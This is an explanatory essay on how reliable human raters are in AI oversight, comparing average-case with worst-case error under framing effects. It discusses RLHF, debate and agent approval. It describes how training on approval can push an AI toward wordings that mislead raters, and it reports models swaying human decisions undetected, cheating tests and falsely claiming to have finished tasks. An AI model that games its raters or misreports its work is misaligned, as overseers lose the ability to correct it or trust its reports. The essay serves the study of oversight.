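# Average-case and worst-case reliability of human raters in AI oversight

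## Human raters, framing effects and two ways to state reliability

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on people to tell good behaviour from bad. These people might mark the better of two chatbot answers, approve a plan, or name the winner of an argument between two AI systems. A rater is anyone, like these people, whose verdict an oversight procedure relies on. Raters make mistakes, and the procedure's designer has to assume something about how many. The usual method is to count the mistakes that raters make on ordinary material, which gives their average-case reliability. A more cautious designer wants to know their worst-case reliability, which is how often they would still be right if someone had arranged the material to mislead them. The two figures can differ greatly for the same raters and the same question, which matters because the AI under review often writes the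 text that the rater reads.

### How AI systems use human verdicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits the method to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained game-playing and robotic agents on people's choices between pairs of examples. With a language model, the process starts when the model gives two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x, and a rater marks the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores yields a predicted probability, in the form that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out:

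P(rater prefers y₁) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. In the last step, the engineers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The reward model scores these answers in place of the raters, and no person reads most of them. Anything that swayed the raters, including a confident tone, can therefore affect the score.

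*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes two variants. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, while constitutional AI has the model criticise its own outputs against written principles and so needs fewer human labels. Human comparisons remain in use, though. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do to improve the company's models.

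In direct approval, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) proposes a step such as deleting a file or sending a payment, and a person allows or refuses it. A mistaken approval takes effect at once. If developers also train the agent on these decisions, it learns which proposals people let through. Review of finished work follows the same pattern on a larger scale, since training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers AI agents that do safety research under human review, optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

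Debate is a proposal for questions that people cannot easily judge unaided. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the wider problem of rewarding good behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge "scalable oversight". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate would help. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that false claims lose because an opponent gains by exposing them. A full argument may have a huge number of branches, so the debaters pick one disputed point, then a disputed point within that one, until they reach something small enough for the judge to settle. The judge rules only on that last point. In the paper's design, a model that simulates human judges makes this ruling. That model inherits the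 flaws of the people it copies and may add more by copying them badly. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the scheme to secure.

### Framing effects

A "presentation" is everything about how options appear that can change without changing the options themselves, such as wording, order, emphasis and any accompanying argument. A framing effect is a change in verdict caused by a change in presentation alone. *Risky choice framing by experience* (Kühberger, 2021) gives the example of ground beef described as 80% lean or 20% fat.

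The classic demonstration of framing effects is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read a version that described the programmes by the number of lives saved. A second group of 155 read the same story with the programmes described by the number of deaths.

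| Group | Programme | Description | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | "200 people will be saved" | 72% |
| First | B | 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 probability of saving nobody | 28% |
| Second | C | "400 people will die" | 22% |
| Second | D | 1/3 probability of no deaths, 2/3 probability of 600 deaths | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, since 200 people live and 400 die under both. B and D are the same gamble. Yet 72% of the students chose the certain outcome when the options were worded in terms of lives saved, and 22% chose it when they were worded in terms of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

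In prospect theory, their explanation, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so most people would rather risk a two-in-three chance of losing 600 than lose 400 for certain.

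The students violated invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should produce the same preference. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman called this principle so basic that theorists tacitly assume it. They also reported a study in which people choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer favored radiation more often when the statistics gave deaths than when they gave survivors. Experienced physicians were no less affected than clinic patients, so hiring experts as raters does not by itself remove the problem.

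The disease problem has no correct answer, since both programmes save 200 lives on average and a sensible person might prefer either. To use it as an example of error, suppose that one programme were better. If it were the certain programme, 28% of the first group and 78% of the second would have chosen wrongly, for an average error rate of 53% over the two wordings. If it were the gamble, the figures would be 72% and 22%, for an average of 47%. Under the less favourable wording, the error rate would be at least 72% whichever programme was better. Tversky and Kahneman designed these two wordings to contrast, and an ordinary change of phrase may have a much smaller effect.

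### Average-case, worst-case and search-limited error

The same arithmetic works for any number of wordings. Suppose a question has two answers, one better than the other. Let F be the set of presentations a rater might see, none of which changes which answer is better. For each presentation f in F, the error rate e(f) is the probability that a rater drawn from the pool picks the worse answer after reading f. Reliability is one minus the error rate.

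Average-case error is the mean of e(f) when presentations come from some probability distribution P, for instance the mix that raters meet when nobody has chosen wordings for their effect:

average-case error = Σ P(f) · e(f)

Worst-case error is the largest value that e(f) takes anywhere in F:

worst-case error = max e(f)

Real searchers have limited time, so a third quantity lies between these two. The search-limited worst case is the error rate under the most misleading presentation that a stated amount of search can find. Suppose that the search consists of N independent draws from P, and that the searcher can tell which of the N is most misleading and uses that one. Then:

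search-limited error = expected value of max(e(f₁), …, e(f_N))

With one draw, this equals the average-case error. It rises towards the worst case as N grows, provided P gives every presentation a nonzero probability.

Average-case and worst-case reliability can differ widely, as an invented example shows. An AI agent offers two fixes for a fault in a payroll program. Both repair the fault, but the second also deletes old records that the company still needs, so the first is better. The agent can describe the choice in five ways, all of which mention the deletion.

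| Wording | Share of normal use | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of what each fix changes | 40% | 3% |
| The same list with the second fix on top | 30% | 4% |
| Short technical summary | 15% | 6% |
| Summary that opens with the speed of each fix | 10% | 8% |
| Summary that presents the deletion as tidying up older entries | 5% | 70% |

Weighted by normal use, the average-case error is 7.6%, so a designer who tested raters on the normal mix might reasonably be satisfied with them. The worst-case error is 70%, on the fifth wording. An agent that drew ten wordings from the normal mix and kept the most misleading one would have a 40% chance of drawing the fifth, and the expected error would be about 32%. All three figures come from the same five rows. The average also depends on how the wordings are weighted, and giving all five equal weight would raise it to 18%.

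Machine-learning researchers had already drawn these distinctions for image classifiers, which small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguished a classifier's expected error, its error under the worst allowed change to each picture, and its error under one particular attack. Because an attack can miss the worst change, the error measured under it can understate the worst case but not overstate it. One protected classifier's accuracy fell from 75% under its designers' evaluation to 0% under a stronger search by Uesato and colleagues. Similarly, a tester who searches for misleading wordings and finds none that does much harm has established only a lower bound on raters' worst-case error.

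For a set of questions, their definition of the worst case takes the maximum rater error across wordings for each question and then averages these maximums, because an AI can choose a different wording for each question. Using the single style of wording that causes the most error across all questions gives a figure that is never higher and is often lower. A stricter standard than either looks only at the worst question, which suits settings where one failure would be a catastrophe.

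Ignoring a small share of the presentations also gives a measure between the mean and the maximum. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) does this for classifiers, on the premise that a few rare cases account for much of the burden of preparing for the worst. Its measure is the smallest error level that presentations exceed at most a share ρ of the time. In the payroll example, setting ρ at 5% excludes the fifth wording and lowers the figure from 70% to 8%. That is sensible if wordings turn up by chance, but not if the agent chooses them, because it would look for wordings in the discarded 5%.

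Random error in verdicts varies from one rater or occasion to the next, so it tends to cancel out when a designer collects more verdicts. Many raters share a systematic error, or one rater repeats it, so more votes do not remove it. In the payroll example, a majority vote of three independent raters cuts the error rate from 3% to 0.3% with the plain list, but raises it from 70% to 78% with the fifth wording. Buhl and colleagues accordingly expect random errors to cancel out over the course of training and worry only about systematic ones.

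An oversight design usually has an error budget, ε, which is the share of wrong human verdicts its designer assumes it can tolerate. With a budget of 10%, the payroll raters pass on the average-case figure but fail on the other two. A post from UK AISI, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, raises the same difficulty about which questions people are asked. People may be wrong on only a small share of the questions they normally receive (the natural distribution), but trained debaters may steer them towards a very different set (the induced distribution), made up mostly of questions they get wrong.

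The designer of an oversight system could plan for raters' average error, because typical error is what people can measure and what most verdicts will contain. Another option is to plan for the maximum error, because a capable AI rewarded for approval has a reason to find the cases that produce it. The designer might instead restrict how hard the AI may search, to keep the error it can find close to the average. A fourth option is to accept that some verdicts will be wrong, in places nobody can predict, and look for a procedure that reaches the right result anyway.

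## The case for using typical error rates

AI developers usually plan for raters' average error, and there are reasons to do so besides convenience. If raters' mistakes are random, developers can remove most of them by collecting more ratings. Experiments on moral judgement suggest that most people give the same answer when a question is reworded. Engineers in other fields also base tolerances on measured conditions, since almost nothing useful could withstand every imaginable input.

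### Random error and majority votes

The formula that converts a gap between two reward scores into a predicted choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. In its original form, each option has a positive strength s:

P(rater prefers option 1) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

Writing each option's strength as e^r, where r is its reward score, gives the logistic version that reward models use. In this model, a rater perceives each option's true score plus random noise and picks the option with the higher total. Raters therefore make the most mistakes when the options are nearly equal, which is also when mistakes matter least. A gap of 0.85 between the true scores gives an error rate of 30%.

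Developers rarely know the right answer to a comparison, so they measure how often raters agree. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the workers who compared answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic reported about 63% agreement that year between its researchers and its crowdworkers. If every comparison has a right answer and two raters err independently at the same rate p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

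agreement = (1 − p)² + p²

Agreement of 73% then implies an error rate of about 16%, and 63% implies about 25%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in taste, in which case the true error rates are lower.

Independent errors of this size are cheap to reduce. A majority of nine raters is wrong only if at least five of them are. If each errs 30% of the time, the chance of that is about 10%:

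Σ C(9, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9 ≈ 0.10

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of nine. Larger panels do even better, as long as each rater is right more than half the time.

| Raters voting | Majority wrong if each errs 30% of the time | Majority wrong if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 9 | 10% | 73% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |

The last column applies when every rater reads a wording that lifts individual error to 60%. Nine raters then reach the wrong majority about 73% of the time, and a larger panel only makes this worse. In Bradley-Terry terms, the wording adds the same amount b to the gap that everyone perceives:

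P(rater prefers option 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + b)

With a true gap of 0.85, a b of −1.25 is enough to produce a 60% error rate. Adding votes does not change b. Agreement rates can't be used to detect the problem either, because the agreement formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p. Raters who are wrong 84% of the time agree with one another as often as raters who are wrong 16% of the time.

A defender of typical rates can accept all this and reply that such wordings are rare. If one question in twenty had the wording that produces 60% error, panels of nine would be wrong about 13% of the time overall, up from 10%. The strength of this reply depends on how much wording usually changes people's answers, which psychologists and philosophers have spent decades trying to measure.

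### How often framing changes a moral judgement

Philosophers took up the question because of moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects make such beliefs unreliable, so people need independent grounds for them. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the existence of framing effects proves little by itself. She asks how likely it is that a frame determined a person's belief, meaning that the person would have formed the opposite belief if the frame alone had been different. She estimates this by subtraction, so if 90% of one group call an action right and 20% of a second group do so under another frame, she puts the chance at 70%.

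One of Demaree-Cotton's cases comes from a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Haidt and Baron. Nick is selling Kathy a Mazda and lies to her about a manufacturing defect that makes a third of that year's cars break down at 50,000 miles. Participants read versions in which the two were strangers, acquaintances or friends, and rated Nick's behaviour after each. When the strangers version came first, 88% rated the lie as worse between friends than between strangers, compared with 66% when the friends version came first. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton concludes that the order had a 22% chance of determining any one participant's judgement, and that 78% would have judged the same way in either order.

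Demaree-Cotton repeated the subtraction for every suitable study she knew of. Across 30 effects, nearly all statistically significant, an average of 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief loses its justification once its chance of error reaches about 45%, well above the 20% of judgements that would have changed. The average also leaves out experiments that found no effect. She expects framing to matter even less in everyday life, because many of the experiments used strange dilemmas on which few people have a settled view. Research outside ethics had found weaker or no framing effects when people held strong attitudes or had a personal stake.

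*How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May, 2019) used the 80% figure in a similar argument. It argues that a critic who wants to discredit a large class of moral beliefs has to show that some faulty influence is their main basis, and that framing is too weak to qualify. In most of the studies Sinnott-Armstrong cited, the average answer stayed on the same side of the scale when the order or wording changed. In a vote, if a frame raises each rater's error rate from 15% to 35%, a majority of nine is still right 83% of the time. A 20-point shift reverses the likely result only when the question was already fairly close.

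However, these arguments concern beliefs about right and wrong, and a rater in AI oversight usually states a preference or picks an option. Demaree-Cotton excluded experiments that ask for preferences or choices, including the disease problem, and remarked that they seem to produce rather large effects. Applying her subtraction method to the disease problem gives 72% minus 22%, or a 50% chance that the wording decided the answer.

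In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2021) object to the subtraction because a difference between two groups is not the probability that a randomly chosen person would have changed their answer. In the Mazda figures, 12% of participants did not rate the lie as worse between friends under one order, and 34% did not under the other. The share of people who would change their answer could be anywhere from 22%, if they all moved in the same direction, to 46%, if the 12% and the 34% were entirely different people.

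The risk is also unevenly spread. Demaree-Cotton says in an aside that it depends on which frame people saw and how they answered. On her assumptions, about 65% of those who read the friends version first and saw no moral difference would have answered differently if the order had been reversed. She also allows that an average of 20% could mean that everyone is susceptible some of the time or that a fifth of people are susceptible all of the time. A company with a small permanent staff of raters would want to know which, because a staff with many susceptible members would keep repeating its mistakes.

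Separating these possibilities requires showing both frames to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argued that even where verdicts are fairly stable, framing can change how strongly people hold them. A similar effect could matter in AI training, because the score gap a reward model learns between two answers depends on the share of raters who prefer each one. If 90% favour an answer under one wording and 70% under another, the same answer wins both times, but the gap falls from 2.2 to 0.85.

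*Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) argued that framing would be a problem even if May's estimates were correct. Their 2021 meta-analysis adds that how much unreliability people can accept depends on the harm a mistake would do. The same is true of an error budget, so a 20% error rate may be tolerable when raters compare two jokes but would be hard to defend when they approve payments.

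In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, Demaree-Cotton later rejected an assumption behind her original test. She argues that an irrelevant factor can change a belief without making it unjustified, for instance if a passing mood leads someone to think harder about a case. Critics of moral intuitions therefore have to show how a frame changes people's judgments as well as by how much. This strengthens the defence of those intuitions but does little for oversight, where a wrong approval does the same damage however carefully the rater reached it.

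### Average effects across many experiments

Reviews that pool many experiments give a better idea of typical effects than any single case. McDonald and colleagues combined 109 articles, with 146 experiments and 49,564 participants, in which moral questions described the same outcomes positively or negatively. When different people saw the two descriptions, they report an average difference between groups of 0.50 standard deviations (d = 0.50). The estimate fell to 0.22 after a statistical correction for journals publishing striking results more readily than weak ones.

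*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes two large reviews of choices between a certain and a risky option, as in the disease problem. Kühberger wrote both, alone or with a colleague. The 1998 review found d = 0.31, and the 2018 review found 0.52 after a correction for publication bias that raised the estimate. He also cites a replication project that pooled all its studies, regardless of their results, and reported 0.60. Kühberger converts 0.60 into a split of 36% against 64%, and the same conversion gives the other figures in the last column.

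| Evidence | d | Equivalent split between the two frames |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements, as published | 0.50 | 38% and 62% |
| Moral judgements, corrected | 0.22 | 45% and 55% |
| Framing experiments, 1998 review | 0.31 | 42% and 58% |
| Framing experiments, 2018 review, corrected | 0.52 | 37% and 63% |
| Disease problem, replication project | 0.60 | 36% and 64% |

Direct counts give similar results. In more than 40 studies resembling the disease problem, 63% of participants chose the certain option when the outcomes were worded as gains and 41% when they were worded as losses. A 2022 project that varied the subject matter, numbers and layout found an average shift of about 26 points. Most of these figures are close to the 20 points that Demaree-Cotton considers tolerable, so the two sides of the philosophical dispute disagree more about how much unreliability is acceptable than about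 how large framing effects are.

These averages are somewhat reassuring for a designer. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between students and other participants, or between online and laboratory studies, which suggests that a figure measured on one group of raters may roughly hold for another. But the averages hide wide variation between tasks, and the moral estimate falls by more than half when corrected, so even the typical effect is uncertain by a factor of two.

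Hiring different people seems unlikely to shrink the framing effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that a high level of academic expertise did not appear to reduce framing or order effects in the moral scenarios they tested. In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, none of the five questionnaires on thinking style and attitude to risk predicted how many inconsistent choices a participant made. Fuller descriptions of the options may not help much either. The effect disappeared in a 2001 experiment that described the certain option as both 200 people saved and 400 dead, but DeKay (2026) reports in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that it can survive complete descriptions.

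### Tolerances based on observed conditions

The case for judging raters by their typical error rates is that a worst-case standard is often too severe to be useful. If raters can be shown any text that an AI could write, worst-case error may be close to 100% on some questions for every group of raters, so it can't help in choosing between groups. Juries and medical second opinions would also fail a worst-case standard. Engineers and manufacturers couldn't operate if they had to rule out every conceivable failure. An engineer designs a bridge for the winds recorded at the site plus a margin, and accepts that a strong enough storm would still bring it down. A factory tests a random sample from each delivery of bolts and keeps the delivery if few enough are faulty.

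Preparing for the worst case can also make ordinary performance worse. In the invented payroll example, raters who read the agent's descriptions had an average error rate of 7.6% and a worst-case rate of 70%. Suppose the company replaced the descriptions with a raw log of altered database entries. Raters find the log hard to read, so their average error rate rises to 20%, but the agent has less room to mislead them, so the worst-case rate falls to 40%. A designer who considered only the worst case would choose the log. But if the agent used its most misleading presentation for some decisions and its normal mix for the rest, the descriptions would lead to fewer mistakes until the misleading share reached about 29%.

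Because of that threshold, it matters how often misleading presentations will occur, and past records can be used to estimate this only if the future resembles them. Engineers can use past wind records to design a bridge because the strength of the wind does not depend on where the bridge is weak. But a factory could not rely on past inspections if its bolt supplier knew which bolts would be tested, because the supplier could pass every inspection with a bad delivery.

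### When presentation is unrelated to its effect

All these arguments assume that the presentation a rater sees is unrelated to its effect on the verdict. The Bradley-Terry model puts mistakes down to random disturbances, the philosophers average over frames, and the engineer relies on past conditions. The assumption has an exact form. Let w(f) be how many times more common presentation f is in real use than it was when the designer measured average error. The error rate in real use is then:

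Σ P(f) · w(f) · e(f) = average-case error + Cov(w, e)

The covariance, Cov(w, e), is positive when the presentations that cause more mistakes have become more common. Average-case error is the right figure when the covariance is zero. Even a modest shift toward the more misleading presentations can push total error over an error budget. In the payroll example, the most misleading wording made up 5% of normal use. If its share rose to 20% and the other wordings kept their relative proportions, total error would rise from 7.6% to about 17%. It would exceed a 10% error budget once the share passed about 9%.

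Demaree-Cotton explicitly treats the frame a person encounters as random, because outside the laboratory neither that person nor anyone else is likely to know which frame is present or which answer it favours. This seems reasonable for most conversations between people, but it is less safe for an AI system whose training depends on raters' decisions, because training can favour persuasive wordings even if nobody has identified them.

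Demaree-Cotton also considers several frames acting at once. If each of k frames had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgement, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.8ᵏ, or 49% for three frames and 67% for five. She knew of no research on how such frames combine, and McDonald and colleagues still called this unclear in 2021. She reports May's view that many small irrelevant influences are unlikely to overwhelm a judgement, because small relevant influences can add up in the same way. That is plausible when the irrelevant influences point in different directions, but less so when someone chooses the wording, order and emphasis to favour the same answer.

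The assumption is safest when the presentation is fixed in advance and raters' verdicts don't affect it afterwards. A test set that people wrote before any rating began would qualify. So would a random sample of finished work in a standard template, provided the AI that produced it had not learned from raters' approval. Designers can also enforce the assumption for features they control, for example by shuffling the order of two answers so that an AI can't gain from position.

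Giving each rater a separately drawn wording reduces errors further, because the raters no longer all share the error caused by one wording. If three payroll raters all read the same randomly drawn wording, their majority is wrong 4.5% of the time on average. If each reads a wording drawn separately from the normal mix, the figure falls to 1.6%. The wordings must come from a source that does not depend on how raters respond, which rules out an agent that writes its own proposals and learns from the raters' approval.

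## The case for assuming the most misleading presentation

Because an agent that learns from raters' approval breaks the condition that the average-case argument relies on, some researchers conclude that designers should plan for the presentation that misleads raters most. The argument goes as follows:

1. The presenter can consider many presentations of the same options.
2. It keeps the presentations that win approval.
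3. Some presentations win approval for reasons unrelated to the merits of the options.
4. Therefore, the presentations that raters see are not typical ones, and they include more of those that win approval without merit.

Selection can make a presentation more misleading than is typical without making it the most misleading one possible. Designers usually can't tell how far the selection has gone, so cautious designers assume the worst case.

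### Selection without malice

An AI can meet these conditions without any intention to deceive. In the payroll example, suppose the agent has wrongly concluded that the second fix, which deletes records the company needs, is the better one, and recommends it every time. Approving the recommendation is then a mistake, so each wording's approval rate a(f) equals its error rate e(f). Suppose also that each round of training makes a wording more common in proportion to its approval rate:

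new share of f = P(f) · a(f) / Σ P(g) · a(g)

The sum in the denominator runs over all five wordings and keeps the shares adding up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Share of the "tidying up" wording | Raters' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 92% | 65% |
| 3 | 99% | 70% |

Real training changes a model more gradually but in the same direction. The agent in this example never models the rater and has no goal beyond the task.

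*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, makes the same point about AI systems that oversee other AI systems. The "adversary" might simply be stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a network's weights slightly after each batch of examples, because training a system on an overseer's feedback also rewards it for exploiting the overseer's mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* goes further, arguing that AI-written safety research could be catastrophically misleading even without scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

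### How well the premises hold

A language model can easily write hundreds of versions of a proposal. Even if it writes only one version per question, training on verdicts from thousands of different questions still reinforces the habits of phrasing that raters favor. But training can't reinforce a very misleading wording that the model never produces.

RLHF reinforces whatever raters approve of. The premise that a system is selected for approval fails if raters' verdicts are never used to change the system, for instance if a person allows or blocks an agent's actions and the developers never use the record. That separation is hard to maintain. A company that chooses between two versions of its agent by user ratings is selecting for approval, and so is an engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions until more of its proposals are approved.

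Framing experiments are evidence that presentations can win approval without merit. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that a pairwise comparison records which response is better but not why, so a reward model cannot directly distinguish a vote for accuracy from a vote for tone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that in Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

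In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute last updated in May 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky bases his version of the argument on the premise that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best available predictor of human ratings therefore predicts the errors too, and gives higher scores to the cases that cause them. Random errors would be much less of a problem. A neural network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. A systematic error makes a wrong label the most common one for some inputs, so the network learns that label instead.

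The conclusion needs more care than its defenders sometimes give it, because training that selects for approval does not always select for error. If the payroll agent recommended the first fix in the plain list, 97% of raters would approve, compared with 70% for the second fix in the misleading wording. If the agent began by recommending each fix half the time, using the normal mix of wordings for both, training on approval under the same rule would make it more honest. The second fix's share of recommendations would fall from 50% to 8% after one round and 3% after two.

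Misleading presentations prevail when the AI can't produce good work or raters can't recognise it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is mainly about the second case. It discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment reveals about a future model. It also cites developers' own figures for the first case. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples.

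### Reliability and security

In 2016, Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, distinguished two ways for human judgement to fail. A reliability failure is rare and random. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If three copies of him decided by majority, two would have to feel the urge on the same day for the group to fail, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. A security failure comes from an input that reliably makes a person behave badly, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. If ten copies of Christiano saw that argument, all ten would fall for it.

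The distinction between average-case and worst-case reliability resembles the one between random and systematic error. But a designer concerned with security asks whether anything is searching for the inputs that cause systematic errors, as well as how often those errors will occur. Christiano wrote that if people aggressively optimise something for human approval, they will probably end up focusing on the possibilities where human judgement is unreasonable.

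He therefore proposed measuring how hard a bad input is to find rather than how common it is. The two measures are equivalent if the searcher can only draw at random, since a one-in-a-million input takes about a million draws to find. But if the searcher learns from its failures, one input can be much easier to find than another that is equally rare. Suppose a proposal has six features, such as its opening, its order and its tone, with ten options for each. Only one of the million possible presentations combines the most misleading option for every feature. If the effects add up, a searcher can test the options for one feature at a time and find that presentation after at most 60 trials, given enough ratings to measure each. If the presentation works only as a complete combination, like a password, testing one feature at a time gives no clue.

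In a companion post, Christiano tried to define difficulty precisely. He took a distribution of questions that a well-meaning person might pick at random and defined a question's complexity as the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, this is the number of bits of selection needed to find the question, with each bit halving the remaining probability. The worst payroll wording, at 5% of normal use, takes only 4.3 bits. Christiano was fairly comfortable assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would include none that could corrupt a careful, well-briefed overseer. He was not comfortable assuming this for 10³⁰ questions (about 100 bits), and he did not know at what point between the two the assumption would fail. These were guesses about an unusually careful person, and he expected to replace the definition with a better one.

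Christiano suggested that a group could be harder to attack than its members if each member saw only small pieces of a question. He called this scheme meta-execution. *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of his approach, later awarded $3,000 for an argument that this kind of improvement is probably harder to achieve than it seems.

### Human values as a classifier

Wei Dai, another early writer on AI safety, compared people to machine-learning systems in 2018. Image classifiers fail on deliberately altered pictures, known as adversarial examples, and Dai saw no reason why human values should be free of similar problems. An AI could exploit such weaknesses even while trying to help. If someone asks an AI to work out what they would like most, it in effect searches for whatever they would rate highest, and some of those ratings may be mistaken. A user might also ask for moral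 arguments and get ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

Dai thought that manipulating people would be easier than protecting them from manipulation. A manipulator can measure its success by checking whether the target now holds the desired view, but a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs and asked what else the comparison implied. Dai replied that it had changed his estimate of how common those inputs are. He had thought of human failures as rare, like software bugs, but now suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations. If Dai is right, a test on ordinary material measures raters inside that region and leaves out most of what an AI could show them.

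Evidence from AI models gives this some support. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that models used as judges performed close to chance in adversarial settings, considerably worse than earlier work had suggested. Their accuracy did not fall steadily as the attacks were optimised for longer, so the unfamiliar material may have lowered accuracy more than the extra optimisation did. These results don't show whether people fail in the same way.

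Another reader asked how a person's values could be mistaken, since they are the standard for judging everything else. Dai answered that values apply to people's mental models of the world, and that these models break down when a situation is strange enough. Christiano had offered a more practical test in 2016, under which an argument has persuaded someone improperly if they would think, after fully understanding how it worked on them, that they should not have been convinced. The reader's objection matters most for questions with no agreed answer, like the disease problem. It matters less for questions like whether a payroll fix deletes needed records, which do not depend on anyone's values.

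### Whether careful reasoning would catch the problem

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. Unlike an image classifier, which cannot examine its own output, people can reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, so they should often be able to notice that something is wrong. Shah expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside familiar environments, but he was not convinced that the same applied to conclusions people reach by explicit reasoning.

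Dai accepted that people have a safeguard in the confusion they feel when their intuition and explicit reasoning disagree. But it can fail if both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons their way to what they already wanted to believe, or if the person is so confident in one that they ignore the other. It is also unclear what a confused person should do next. Dai thought the safeguard was probably good enough to stop people exploiting one another much of the time, with cults and conspiracy theories among the exceptions, but that it would fail under heavier optimisation.

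Shah said that he agreed on balance. His one reservation was that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved, whereas classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they trained on. He also hoped that developers could train the people who supervise AI not to have these problems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists careful selection of judges, training and better interfaces as ways to improve human judgement, but predicts that they will be insufficient.

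Newer evidence bears on Shah's objection, although it was not designed to test the worst case. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that AI outputs are becoming "more strategically optimised" and that the human at the end of the oversight process is fast becoming its weakest part. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Some raters worked alone, while others saw three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short rationale, or reviewed a task that a model had divided into parts and largely filled in.

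| Accuracy of three-rater panels | Alone | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, divided tasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong, candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions the model got wrong, divided tasks | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. On two of the datasets, when the model's top answer was wrong but the list also included a correct one, raters who picked from the list chose the correct answer only 11% and 16% of the time. The raters did not know which answer was the model's top one. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions are observational and do not establish that the help caused the drop in corrections. Still, nobody had selected the rationales to mislead, so the results are a warning against relying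 on raters to notice when an AI's plausible explanation is wrong.

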